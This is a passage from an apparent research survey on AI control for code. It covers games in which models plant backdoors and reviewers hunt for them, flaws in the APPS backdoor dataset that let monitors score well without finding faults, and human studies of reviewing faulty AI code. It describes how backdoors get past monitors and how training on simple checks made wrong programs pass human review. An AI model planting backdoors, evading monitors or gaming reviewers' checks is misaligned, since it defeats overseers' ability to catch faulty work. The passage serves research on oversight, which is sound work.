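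An invented game shows why the slopes matter. Suppose that a model with a general score of 1100 has a game score of 400 as a reviewer and 0 as an author, and that each further point of general score adds 1 point to its reviewer score and 1.5 to its author score. When two models at 1100 play each other, the reviewer wins 91% of the time. At a general score of 1900, the reviewer and author scores would both be 1200, and the reviewer would win only half the time. Above that level, a model would be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

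In Backdoor Code, reviewers at the low end of general skill scored higher than authors with the same general skill. Authors' scores rose faster as general skill increased, however, while reviewers' scores stayed nearly flat. Engels and colleagues say that a future model could therefore do better as an author than as a reviewer, provided authors' scores do not soon level off. By contrast, in a debate game where a weaker model judges an argument between two others, the judge improved with general skill and the debaters did not.

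### Why stronger authors won more often

The line for authors is steeper mainly because fewer of the stronger models' attempts failed before any reviewer saw them. Engels and colleagues separated the first two conditions from the third and found that stronger models produced more backdoors that passed the tests and worked on their trigger. Once a backdoor worked, the reviewer was no more likely to miss it when a stronger model had written it.

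A formula makes the distinction clear. Let v be the share of problems on which the author model produces a working backdoor, and let c be the reviewer's catch rate on those. The reviewer loses only if the backdoor works and escapes notice, so:

reviewer's win rate = 1 − v × (1 − c)

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of working backdoors. The reviewer wins 88% of games against an author model that produces a working backdoor on 30% of problems, and 76% against a stronger author model that produces one on 60%. The stronger author is about 146 Elo points ahead of the weaker one, although the reviewer catches the same share of working backdoors from both.

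Working backdoors were hard to produce because the APPS tests are thorough and the author model can't see them. The author model's score therefore measures programming ability as well as the ability to get past a reviewer. With weaker tests, more attempts would count as working, and the score would rise even if the reviewers stayed the same.

A reviewer's high score may reflect a readiness to flag programs more than skill at spotting backdoors. Under the rules as Engels and colleagues describe them, the reviewer sees only programs with a working backdoor, so a reviewer who flagged every program would win every game. Because the game includes no sound programs, it can't measure how often a reviewer flags them by mistake.

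Engels and colleagues also note that their backdoors are simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. Each backdoor is contained in one short program, whereas a real attack may be spread over several files. The models that wrote the backdoors did so because a prompt told them to, and a model trained to act against its overseers might behave differently.

### The 10% estimate for nested oversight

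Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check an even stronger one. The hope is that several small steps will succeed where one large step would fail. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In the invented game above, suppose the first reviewer has a general score of 1100 and the final author model has 1500. In a single step, the reviewer has a game score of 400 against the author's 600 and succeeds 24% of the time. If an intermediate model at 1300 is added, the first reviewer faces an author with a game score of 300 and succeeds 64% of the time. The intermediate model then reviews with a game score of 600, equal to the final author's, and succeeds half the time. Both steps succeed 32% of the time, compared with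 24% for the single step. With three equal steps, the figure falls to 31%, because the smaller gaps no longer make up for the additional chance of failure.

Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to Backdoor Code to estimate the chance of success when the final author model is 400 points above the first reviewer in general skill. With the best number of steps, it was 10.0%. For their other games, the estimates at the same gap were 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

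The 10.0% is an extrapolation that assumes both lines continue beyond the data without levelling off. The strongest of the 14 models was 274 points above the weakest, so no pair in the experiment had a gap of 400. Even the strongest authors did not win significantly more than half of their games against the weakest reviewers.

The author models' line should level off, because an author model can't produce working backdoors on more than 100% of problems. At v = 1, the formula for the reviewer's win rate reduces to c, the catch rate. If stronger authors continue to gain only by producing more working backdoors, a reviewer that catches 60% of them will win at least 60% of games in a single step. A much lower rate would require either a reviewer with a very low catch rate or author models whose working backdoors are harder to spot, which these experiments did not find. The estimate is therefore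 more useful as a worked example of the method than as a forecast.

### A public dataset of backdoored programs

The author models in Backdoor Code had to produce new faults for every test. Other researchers use a fixed collection, the public APPS backdoor dataset. Of the 1,375 programs in its standard test set, 172 have a backdoor, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in extended-thinking mode, and the other 1,203 are sound. A fixed collection lets everyone score reviewers on the same programs, and the sound programs let them measure false alarms.

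*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) scored 24 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on this test set. It found no panel of them that beat the best single reviewer by more than the choice of panel could explain. The study followed one by Koran and colleagues. Jha reports that they built reviewers from GPT-4.1-mini and found that 94.6% of their varied five-member panels beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost.

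Both studies first remove the comments from every program, because comments in the backdoored programs often mention the backdoor. Otherwise, a reviewer could identify those programs from the comments alone. The two groups of programs still differ in other ways.

### A word count that beats most reviewers

Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, tested how well a simple classifier could do on the same test set. They trained it on the frequencies of words and pairs of words in each program, with comments removed. The classifier learns which of these are more common in one group of programs than in the other and uses that to score each new program, without running the code or following its logic.

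The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.806 on the test set, compared with a median of 0.610 for the 24 models that Jha had scored. It beat 20 of them, and the four that did better all have at least 24 billion parameters. To check whether this was luck, Debsarkar and Nahata shuffled the labels and repeated the training 1,000 times. In 95% of these runs the classifier scored below 0.541.

The comparison is uneven because the word-count classifier learned from 1,209 training problems, each with a sound and a backdoored solution, while the model reviewers had only a prompt. The classifier could therefore outscore them without being better at reviewing code. Its score shows how well backdoored solutions can be predicted from the training examples without finding any faults.

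Debsarkar and Nahata attribute this to how the dataset was built. The sound programs are human contestants' solutions from APPS, while language models wrote all the backdoored ones. People and models write code differently, for example in variable names and layout, and these differences remain after comments are removed. A classifier that learns to recognize model-written code can therefore pick out most of the backdoored programs, whether or not it detects the backdoors.

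The dataset also contains programs in which a model tried to plant a backdoor but the backdoor never takes effect, and these provide a good test of this explanation. When Debsarkar and Nahata gave the classifier two solutions to the same problem, one sound and one with a working backdoor, it ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious in 93.5% of cases. With failed backdoors, it still did so in 87.9% of cases. Most of its success therefore does not depend on the program being faulty.

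The classifier also works across author models. The training backdoors came from different sources than the test backdoors, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, so it could not have learned only patterns specific to the model that wrote the test set. But some models' backdoors are easier to recognize than others. Against the same human programs, the AUROC ranged from 0.748 for backdoors by GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.931 for those by o3-mini. A reviewer's score on such a dataset could therefore depend on which model wrote the faulty programs, even if the faults were equally hard to find.

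### Labels that depend on the problem

A second classifier did nearly as well without any code as input. Debsarkar and Nahata gave it only each problem's difficulty, description length and number of test cases. It reached an AUROC of 0.766 and also beat 20 of the 24 model reviewers.

This was possible because of how the test set assigns its labels. Each problem contributes only one program. If a model produced a working backdoor for the problem, the test set includes the backdoored program. If the attempt failed, it includes the human solution, which counts as sound. Of the 892 test problems with an attempted backdoor, the attempt failed on 720 and succeeded on 172.

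A backdoored program is more likely to pass all of a problem's tests when there are few of them, so problems with fewer tests are more likely to end up with a backdoored program. If one problem had five tests and another had sixty, someone who knew only those numbers could often guess correctly that the first program was backdoored and the second was sound. In the test set, problems with a backdoored program have about 21 tests on average, compared with 39 for the rest.

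The 0.766 comes from a classifier that Debsarkar and Nahata trained and tested on different parts of the test set. When they trained it on problems outside the test set, its AUROC fell to 0.298, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The relation is reversed outside the test set because many of the sound programs there belong to problems with only two or three tests, which the test set excludes. When they limited the training problems to those with at least four tests, as in the test set, the classifier scored 0.629 and beat 14 of the reviewers.

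The leak from the problem is less of a concern for most reviewers than the leak from the author's style. A model that reads a program and its task normally isn't told how many hidden tests there are, and it could learn whether a higher number makes a backdoor more or less likely only from labelled examples selected in the same way. It may still notice related features, such as the problem's difficulty. An experimenter can avoid the leak from the problem entirely by including both a sound and a backdoored solution for every problem, since both then share the same problem facts.

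### What happens when one model writes everything

If the word classifier works by detecting who wrote a program, it should lose most of its advantage when a single author writes both the sound and the backdoored programs. Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model than the ones that wrote the original backdoors, write a sound solution and a backdoored one for each problem in separate requests. They did the same with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then retrained the classifier on the new pairs and on the original pairs for the same problems.

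They compare the two results with a ratio that measures how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing is left:

share of advantage retained = (AUROC with one author − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

A ratio of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance once both programs have the same author, and a ratio of 1 means it does as well as before. On the 99 problems for which Sonnet 5 produced a working backdoor, the AUROC was 0.749 on the new pairs and 0.789 on the original ones. The ratio is therefore 0.249/0.289, or 0.86.

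| Author of both programs | Problems | Working backdoors | AUROC, new pairs | AUROC, original pairs | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, all attempts | 611 | 2 | 0.534 | 0.856 | 0.10 |
| Sonnet 5, all attempts | 623 | 14 | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 5, working backdoors only | 99 | 99 | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.86 |

With Haiku 4.5 the advantage almost disappears, as the explanation predicts, but with Sonnet 5 most of it remains. This is partly because the two requests were worded differently, and Sonnet 5 organized its programs differently in response. When Debsarkar and Nahata used nearly the same wording for both requests, the ratio for Sonnet 5 fell from 0.69 to 0.39 on all attempts and from 0.86 to 0.66 on working backdoors. Differences between prompts can therefore reveal the label, much as differences between authors can.

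The ratio of 0.86 in the last row of the table is the least certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 1.09, so it is unclear whether having one author made the pairs any harder to separate. The higher ratio may come from the problems on which a working backdoor was possible rather than from the backdoors themselves. On the 64 problems that appear in both Sonnet 5 rows, the ratio was 0.82 with the first set of backdoors and 0.75 with the working ones.

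In another design, the model alters its own sound program, just as the author in the Backdoor Code game starts from a finished solution. The two programs are then almost identical. The ratio was 0.37 across 427 pairs. Debsarkar and Nahata did not use this design for their main results because the original pairs are much less alike, and a change in similarity would have confounded the comparison.

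Swapping one group of programs at a time gave clearer evidence about authorship. The table shows the four possible pairings on the problems with working backdoors. Sonnet 5 read each problem and program as a reviewer and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The last column gives its AUROC.

| Sound programs by | Backdoored programs by | Word classifier | Sonnet 5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
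| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

The word classifier does best in the two middle rows, where the authors differ most. Replacing only the old backdoors with ones from a newer model would move the dataset from the first row to the second. The backdoors would be more up to date, but it would be easier to tell the backdoored programs from the clean ones without finding the backdoors.

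### Whether model reviewers use these shortcuts

Debsarkar and Nahata show that it is possible to predict the labels without detecting a fault, so a high score is not enough to prove that a reviewer detects faults. They do not show that any published reviewer relies on these clues, and their own experiments suggest that at least one strong reviewer relies on something else.

In the table above, Sonnet 5's score as a reviewer changes little when the sound programs are ones it wrote instead of ones people wrote. The difference between 0.944 and 0.966 could come from just scoring the same programs twice, since Sonnet 5 often gives a program a different score the second time. Its results depend much more on who wrote the backdoors.

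The most informative case is the larger set of 623 attempts by Sonnet 5, only 14 of which worked. The word classifier very easily distinguished these attempts from sound programs written by people, with an AUROC of 0.981. Sonnet 5 scored 0.446 as a reviewer, slightly worse than guessing. This low score reflects well on it, because almost none of the programs labelled as backdoored had a working backdoor.

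When false alarms were limited to 2% of sound programs, Sonnet 5 caught 78% of the older models' backdoors that remained after Debsarkar and Nahata removed invalid ones, and the word classifier caught 36%. The classifier's AUROC partly reflects rankings that a reviewer who can flag only a limited number of programs would never use.

There is less direct evidence about the 24 open-weight reviewers. Jha found that a model's skill with one author's backdoors very closely predicted its skill across six authors, and concluded that the reviewers were not responding to one author's style. But in both tests people wrote the sound programs and models wrote the faulty ones. A reviewer that recognized model-written code in general would also do well with all six authors, as the word classifier did with author models it had not seen in training. Swapping the authors of the sound programs, as in the table,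 would help show whether the reviewers were detecting backdoors or recognizing model-written code.

Debsarkar and Nahata worry more about reviewers that learn from such data. They ran only two model reviewers, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and neither was trained on the pairs. A model trained on them could learn the authors' habits instead of the faults, because the habits are easier to pick up. The same could happen if a program automatically revised a reviewer's prompt to raise its score. A tutorial for DSPy, a library for building and tuning such systems, uses pairs from this dataset. Its reviewer ranked 69% to 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 90% for the word classifier.

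### Backdoors with invalid triggers

A more basic problem with the dataset's labels is that some of the backdoors are not faults. The dataset counts a backdoor as working if the program passes its tests and gives a different output from a sound program on the trigger, even if the problem does not allow the trigger as an input.

For example, a problem may state that M is never greater than N, while the trigger has M greater than N. A correct program may do anything on such an input, including crash, so a different output does not make the program wrong. Debsarkar and Nahata found that 17 of the 172 backdoored programs in the test set had only an illegal trigger of this kind. Another seven gave a wrong answer on a public test, so they did not meet the first condition. The dataset had passed them because it compares numbers with a tolerance, which let 47610330 count as equal to the correct answer,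 47610390. In total, 24 of the 172 backdoors, about one in seven, failed the checks.

The checks work as follows:

1. An input validator, like the ones He and colleagues use for test inputs, checks whether the trigger is legal. Claude models wrote the validators without seeing any triggers, and each validator accepts all the stored test inputs for its problem.
2. If the trigger is legal, the backdoored program has to give a different output on it from the majority of up to ten human solutions that pass the tests.
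3. If either check fails, a search changes one or two numbers in the trigger or in a public test input. It tries up to 40 legal inputs made this way, and the backdoor still counts as real if the program is wrong on any of them.

The search is short and may have missed legal inputs on which some of the rejected programs are wrong, so the number of invalid backdoors from this step is an upper limit. Removing the 24 programs made little difference to the results on the whole test set. The word classifier's AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.817, and the model reviewers' AUROCs rose by a median of 0.010.

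The checks matter much more when an experimenter compares two author models, because one may produce more invalid backdoors than the other. On the 99 problems for which Sonnet 5 had produced an apparently working backdoor, the checks removed 14 of the older models' backdoors but 40 of Sonnet 5's. Of those 40, 34 had only an illegal trigger. In the other six, the program gave the right answer on its trigger. (The prompt had not told Sonnet 5 that the trigger must be legal.)

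Before the checks, Sonnet 5's backdoors appeared far harder to catch than the older models' backdoors. The table shows Sonnet 5's catch rates as a reviewer, with the threshold set to flag 2% of the sound programs.

| | Older models' backdoors | Sonnet 5's backdoors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 problems, before the checks | 77% | 37% | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) |
| The 54 problems where both backdoors are real | 78% | 61% | 0.17 (0.0002 to 0.32) |

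The previous section's formula for strict tests, (1 − u) × c + u × f, can explain the 37%. If the 40 rejected programs are correct, the share of mistaken labels, u, is 40/99, or about 0.40. With a true catch rate, c, of 0.61 and a false alarm rate, f, of 0.02, the formula gives a measured catch rate of 0.366 + 0.008, or about 37%. The reviewer would then seem to miss most of Sonnet 5's backdoors largely because about two fifths of the programs labeled as backdoored have no backdoor.

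For the older models the same calculation gives 67%, well below the measured 77%, so invalid labels can't be the only influence. The reviewer scored 12 older-model programs whose backdoors were invalid because they had only an illegal trigger, and it still gave five of them a suspicion score of 60 or more. The 54 remaining problems may also differ from the 45 that the checks excluded, so Debsarkar and Nahata attribute part of the fall from 0.40 to 0.17 to the change in problems.

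The remaining difference of 0.17 is weak evidence that newer models write backdoors that are harder to catch. Its interval barely excludes zero, and the threshold depends on the two most suspicious of only 99 sound programs. If the reviewer may flag 5% of sound programs, the difference shrinks to 0.08 and its interval includes zero. If Sonnet 5's own sound programs set the 2% threshold, the catch rates are 83% and 74%. Sonnet 5 may also judge its own code differently from other code. Haiku 4.5, which wrote none of these programs, had an AUROC of 0.850 on the older models' backdoors and 0.822 on Sonnet 5's.

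The same caution applies to the Backdoor Code game. Its second condition requires a wrong output on the trigger, but none of the conditions Engels and colleagues list requires the trigger to be legal. If some of the working backdoors had illegal triggers, v was too high, and the reviewers lost games over programs they were right to accept. Illegal triggers would also skew the comparison between weak and strong authors if one group produced them more often.

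### Checks for future datasets

Debsarkar and Nahata recommend that experimenters report the scores of simple classifiers alongside any reviewer's score. These classifiers should include one that counts words, one that uses only facts about the problem and one that uses only the length of the program. Experimenters should also report the classifiers' scores on shuffled labels. If a reviewer does no better than the simple classifiers, its score is not evidence that it can find faults. If it does much better, it must be using something that they miss, although it may also be using the shortcuts.

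They also recommend pairing each group of programs with code by a different author, as in their swapping experiment, to see whether the score depends on the faults or on who wrote the code. Before comparing catch rates for several author models, the experimenter should confirm that every trigger is a legal input and that the program handles it incorrectly. If these checks reveal a shortcut, they suggest having one model write both groups from the same prompt and choosing the sound examples regardless of whether an attempted backdoor succeeded.

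Honest and harmful records can differ in length even when the same authors produced both. Debsarkar and Nahata looked at five further datasets of AI agents carrying out longer tasks, with the same three models producing both kinds of record. In four of the five, character count alone separated the two groups better than chance, with an AUROC of up to 0.802. Experimenters therefore have to run the simple classifiers even on datasets with matched authors.

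## People judging programs with known faults

A model can review thousands of programs quickly, but a person may need an hour for one, so experiments with human reviewers are small. They also differ so much in the time, tools and pay they give reviewers that their results are hard to compare.

Three of the main experiments date from 2024, when the models writing the code were far weaker than they are now. Wen and colleagues had students accept or reject APPS programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors wrote comments on ChatGPT's code. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), programmers repaired faulty programs. In a 2025 pilot, people looked for planted backdoors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people worked with a coding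 agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted fault.

| Study | Reviewers | Time per program | Tools | Pay | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, verdicts | 10 students | 10 minutes at most | Could write and run tests | $1 to $9 per verdict | All the problem's APPS tests |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years of Python | About 50 minutes (median) | Could run code and consult manuals | Paid contractors | A written description of a known bug |
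| Wen and colleagues, repairs | 11 experts and 19 non-experts | Around 70 minutes without help | A debugging site with sample tests | $30 an hour | Hidden tests, run on the repaired program |
| Auditing pilot, 2025 | 11 people from AI safety research | 90 seconds at most | A small model's notes on some programs | Paid, with a prize for accuracy | Record of the planted backdoor |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people, mostly intermediate in Python | About 6 to 11 minutes on average | Could run code, question the agent and see pass-or-fail checks | Paid for their time | Record of the planted fault |

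### Training a model on the checks people make

Developers often train models to produce outputs that people approve of. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes wrong programs harder to catch. On 250 APPS problems, they compared programs by a code model with 7 billion parameters before and after further training. They hired 20 students to judge the programs and kept ten after a trial round, dropping those who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or who rejected programs because their own tests used the wrong input format. The remaining students didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and none saw the same problem twice.

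Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train the model, so they needed an automatic reward that imitated human checking. They first watched people check programs, and found that these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many programs written by the untrained version of the model passed it. Under this rule, the one-line leap-year function would earn the full reward if the two simplest tests were 2023 and 2024.

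This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The full set of tests, which supplied the label, had a correlation of only 0.49 with students' verdicts. Training on the two simple tests therefore pushed the model towards what people check, which differs from what makes a program correct.

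After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students accepted rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems where the model wrote a wrong program both before and after training, the share the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If "unsure" counts as a rejection, the share of these wrong programs that they caught fell from about 70% to 52%.

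The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained version's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. However, the trained version's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while the untrained version's typically failed the first one. The trained version's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests.

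Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for passing all of a problem's tests, and had students review programs for 160 of the 250 problems. This time the model wrote more correct programs, and the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose much less than with the two-test reward. The students' confidence also matched their accuracy better. This suggests that the harm came from rewarding the model for passing a few simple checks, not from further training itself. But the remedy requires a thorough set of tests, and a developer who had one would not depend on human verdicts.

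The evidence comes from one small model and ten students with similar backgrounds. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained version's programs, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The students' stated confidence is hard to interpret because of how they were paid. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. "Unsure" earned $2. If a student's verdict has a chance p of being right, the expected pay is:

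- at full confidence: 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- at 75% confidence: 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Full confidence pays more whenever p is above 1/6, so a student trying to earn the most would never choose anything else. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities.

### Bugs that contractors inserted

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family meant to help reviewers by writing critiques of code. A critique is a list of comments, each attached to a passage that the model flags as faulty.

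McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, so that the faults would be known. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They were also asked to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although this wasn't strictly enforced. The rule made the bugs harder for models to find, so it did not favour the model critics over the human ones.

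Inserting bugs could have left traces that identify the altered programs, as in the APPS backdoor dataset. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models of several sizes to distinguish altered code from other code. Small models did poorly, which suggests there was no easy clue. Larger models did better, so the check doesn't rule out subtler clues.

The experimenters then collected critiques of the altered code from contractors, from ChatGPT and from CriticGPT. Contractors rated four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them. They had the description of the known bug in front of them and answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

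- whether the critique mentioned the known bug
- whether it missed any other serious problem
- whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs
- how good it was overall

Both models mentioned many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the gap: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers note that better human reviewers surely exist, but these were experienced contractors from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

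### More comments, more invented bugs

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report one that isn't there. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the real bug and a 15% chance of reporting a nonexistent one, independently of the other comments. A critique with four comments then has a 59% chance of identifying the real bug and a 48% chance of reporting at least one nonexistent bug. With eight comments, these chances rise to 83% and 73%.

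McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. CriticGPT generated 28 possible critiques of each program, and the search picked the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality rating + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger length bonus selects longer critiques, which cover more of the serious problems but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not establish which balance was best, because they would have had to train a separate author model with each setting and compare the results.

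Combining a person with CriticGPT improved the trade-off between finding real problems and reporting false ones. The experimenters filled in the contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit or delete. These joint critiques covered more of the serious problems than contractors working alone did. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, but were no more thorough. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false claims.

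### Inserted bugs and bugs found in ordinary use

McAleese and colleagues also used a set of natural errors from ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. During routine rating, a contractor had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. On this set, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. They preferred the joint critiques to those by contractors alone in 60.4%. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the conventional 95% intervals. A 95% interval around the 62.8% figure would run from about 58% to 67%.

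| | Inserted bugs | Bugs found in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A contractor edited the code | ChatGPT made the mistake |
| How the bug became known | The person who inserted it described it | A contractor noticed it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Preference for model critiques over human ones | More than 80% | 62.8% for CriticGPT |

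Model critics had a smaller advantage on the natural errors, probably for more than one reason. Human reviewers did better on this set, which left less room for improvement. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, and its lead over ChatGPT was larger on those than on natural ones. Without the search, it learned to leave out several kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

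The natural errors aren't a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes either, because the set includes only errors that the original rater caught. Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with errors that people overlook. Inserted bugs can include such errors, but only ones that a contractor thought of inserting. Neither set can show how often reviewers catch the errors that a model makes in ordinary use.

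### From better critiques to better verdicts

Reviewers may prefer one critique over another without making better decisions with its help. McAleese and colleagues tested the effect on decisions more directly in a smaller experiment with contest problems. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions by an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices.

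The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to each hard problem to find suitable pairs, but sampled only one critique of each solution. The early critic also lacked the search used in the main experiments. The result is therefore little evidence about what a stronger critic could do. But this experiment is the paper's closest match to the basic design for testing oversight, and the critic's help made no clear difference.

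The 2025 pilot addressed a similar question about backdoors. Each of the 11 participants judged 20 C++ programs, for 220 judgments in all. They knew about half the programs had a backdoor. For a random selection of the programs, they also saw an analysis by GPT-4o mini, a small model that had rated how suspicious the code was.

The participants' median accuracy was 60%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o mini alone. The model's AUROC was 0.64, and its accuracy is slightly inflated because it uses the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on these programs. The median participant's result is close to chance, since someone who guesses on 20 programs will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

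Seeing the model's notes did not raise median accuracy overall, although the most accurate participants did better with them. On the ten backdoors that the researcher running the pilot considered hardest, the notes raised median accuracy from about 16% to 36%. Every program in this group had a backdoor, so accuracy here is the share of backdoors caught, and the increase could come partly from participants being more willing to flag programs.

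The researcher distrusted these results, mainly because 90 seconds was too short. The pilot was meant to test people as slow, careful auditors, but the time limit allowed only a quick first pass. One participant who tied for the highest accuracy said he hadn't read most of the problems or tried to understand the code. He had mostly scanned for odd-looking lines and read the model's summary when there was one. Some participants had never used C++ and barely beat chance. The sample was also too small for a firm conclusion about the hardest backdoors. The researcher expected that people with plenty of time would catch nearly all backdoors of this kind, but the pilot did not test that.

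### Splitting a program into parts

Another way to help reviewers is to make the program easier to understand. In the decomposition study by Wen and colleagues, a model rewrote a program as several smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The rewritten program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so that rewriting did not fix the faults. If eight attempts failed this check, the researchers used the original program.

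The participants had to repair the programs. All 30 problems came from APPS and CodeContests, and GPT-4's solution to each had failed at least one test. The 11 experts could solve the hardest class of problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and six had won medals in national or international contests. The 19 non-experts could solve LeetCode's medium problems but few of its hard ones. The participants worked for 177 hours in total.

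Wen and colleagues measured how useful a decomposition was by the quality of the program throughout the repair:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Here q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of work, and T is the time limit. Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests at first and the limit is 60 minutes. If someone repairs it completely after 30 minutes, the value is 0.2 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 36. If a better decomposition lets them finish after 10 minutes, it is 0.2 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 52. The value is therefore higher when the final program is better or the repair is faster.

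The researchers had participants repair different decompositions of the same programs and comment on what had helped them. They gave GPT-4 examples of these repairs and comments, and had it criticise, revise and rank new decompositions. In 78.1% of cases, GPT-4 correctly predicted which of two decompositions people would repair more effectively. People who compared the two without repairing them were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. An experimenter who asks reviewers which aid looks more useful may therefore choose the wrong one.

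| | Fully repaired without help | Fully repaired with decomposition | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |

The increase in speed is measured by the time needed to reach a given quality. For example, non-experts needed 40 minutes to produce programs that passed 68% of the test cases on average, but only 12 minutes with decomposition. With decomposition, they did about as well as experts without it, which is the kind of result researchers look for in a sandwiching experiment. Most of the benefit came from hard problems. Decomposition made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in less than 25 minutes.

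Repairing a program known to be wrong is easier in one respect than reviewing one that may be right, because the person already knows there is a fault to find. The experiment included no correct programs, so it could not measure false alarms. Wen and colleagues also did not test decomposition on programs with subtle, misleading errors, which they list as a limitation. Such errors are common in the programs that their later experiment produced by training on two simple tests, so it is unknown whether decomposition would have helped the students in that experiment.

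Other help with repairs can make programmers do worse. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a debugging experiment in which programmers without a language model solved more tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly than those who had one.

### Experiments since 2025

Few experiments since 2025 have measured how well people review code with known faults when they have help from AI. Most test a narrower task or have no comparison group working without AI.

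The study by Dissanayake and colleagues most closely resembles how people now use coding agents. Each participant completed six Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one faulty program that failed the automatic checks, and one program with a "silent defect", which passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read, run and edit the code or ask the agent about it before handing it in.

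Participants found and repaired the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs had performed. The improvement may reflect this feedback, practice, or both. The share of defects they noticed may be somewhat higher than 39%, since noticing a defect but failing to repair it would count as a miss.

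Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 on the others. This doesn't prove that spending longer helps people find faults, because repairing a fault also takes time. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so an average over a handful of tasks depends heavily on which ones the experimenter chose.

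A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the second group contained only six people.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, lines of code that state a condition the program must satisfy, such as a total never being negative. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Counting every inaccurate judgment of a correct assertion as a rejection gives a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%.

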